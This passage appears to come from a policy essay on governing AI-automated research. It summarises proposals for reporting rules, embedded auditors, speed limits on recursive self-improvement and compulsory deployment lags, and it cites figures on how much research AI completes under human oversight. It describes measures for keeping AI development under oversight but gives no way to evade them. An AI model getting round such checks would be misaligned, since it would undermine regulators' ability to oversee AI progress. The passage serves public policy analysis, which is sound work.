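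Regulators can't tell whether a company has crossed one of these thresholds without inspectors who can see inside it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that existing reporting rules either cover companies' internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify what to report. The paper's 22 contributors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It proposes that governments consider requiring standard figures on how companies divide research spending, how much of the research AI does, and how fast algorithms improve. It also suggests placing auditors inside companies, and compares them to the inspectors used by the NRC and US bank regulators.

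Some of these numbers have started to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and where the company's computing goes. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This share is only an input to the gain, but a regulator could check it every month. Chan and colleagues do not say how much automation should trigger stronger oversight, and leave governments to weigh the trade-offs.

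Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would include embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A speed limit is a cutoff set by convention on what a loop produces, so regulators could enforce it without knowing the gain. But they would need an agreed unit of progress, and Lewis doubts they can have one.

Dean and Larsen also discuss a deployment lag, which would lengthen the generation time by requiring a company to wait before using a new model in its own research. At a gain of 2, replacing a three-month generation with a compulsory one-year wait would cut a year's growth from sixteenfold to twofold. The gain would stay above one, but people would have a year to examine each model before it helped to build the next. Inspectors would mainly have to check dates and records of which model did which work. A company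 that ignored the rule, or a country that never agreed to it, would complete four generations while the others completed one.
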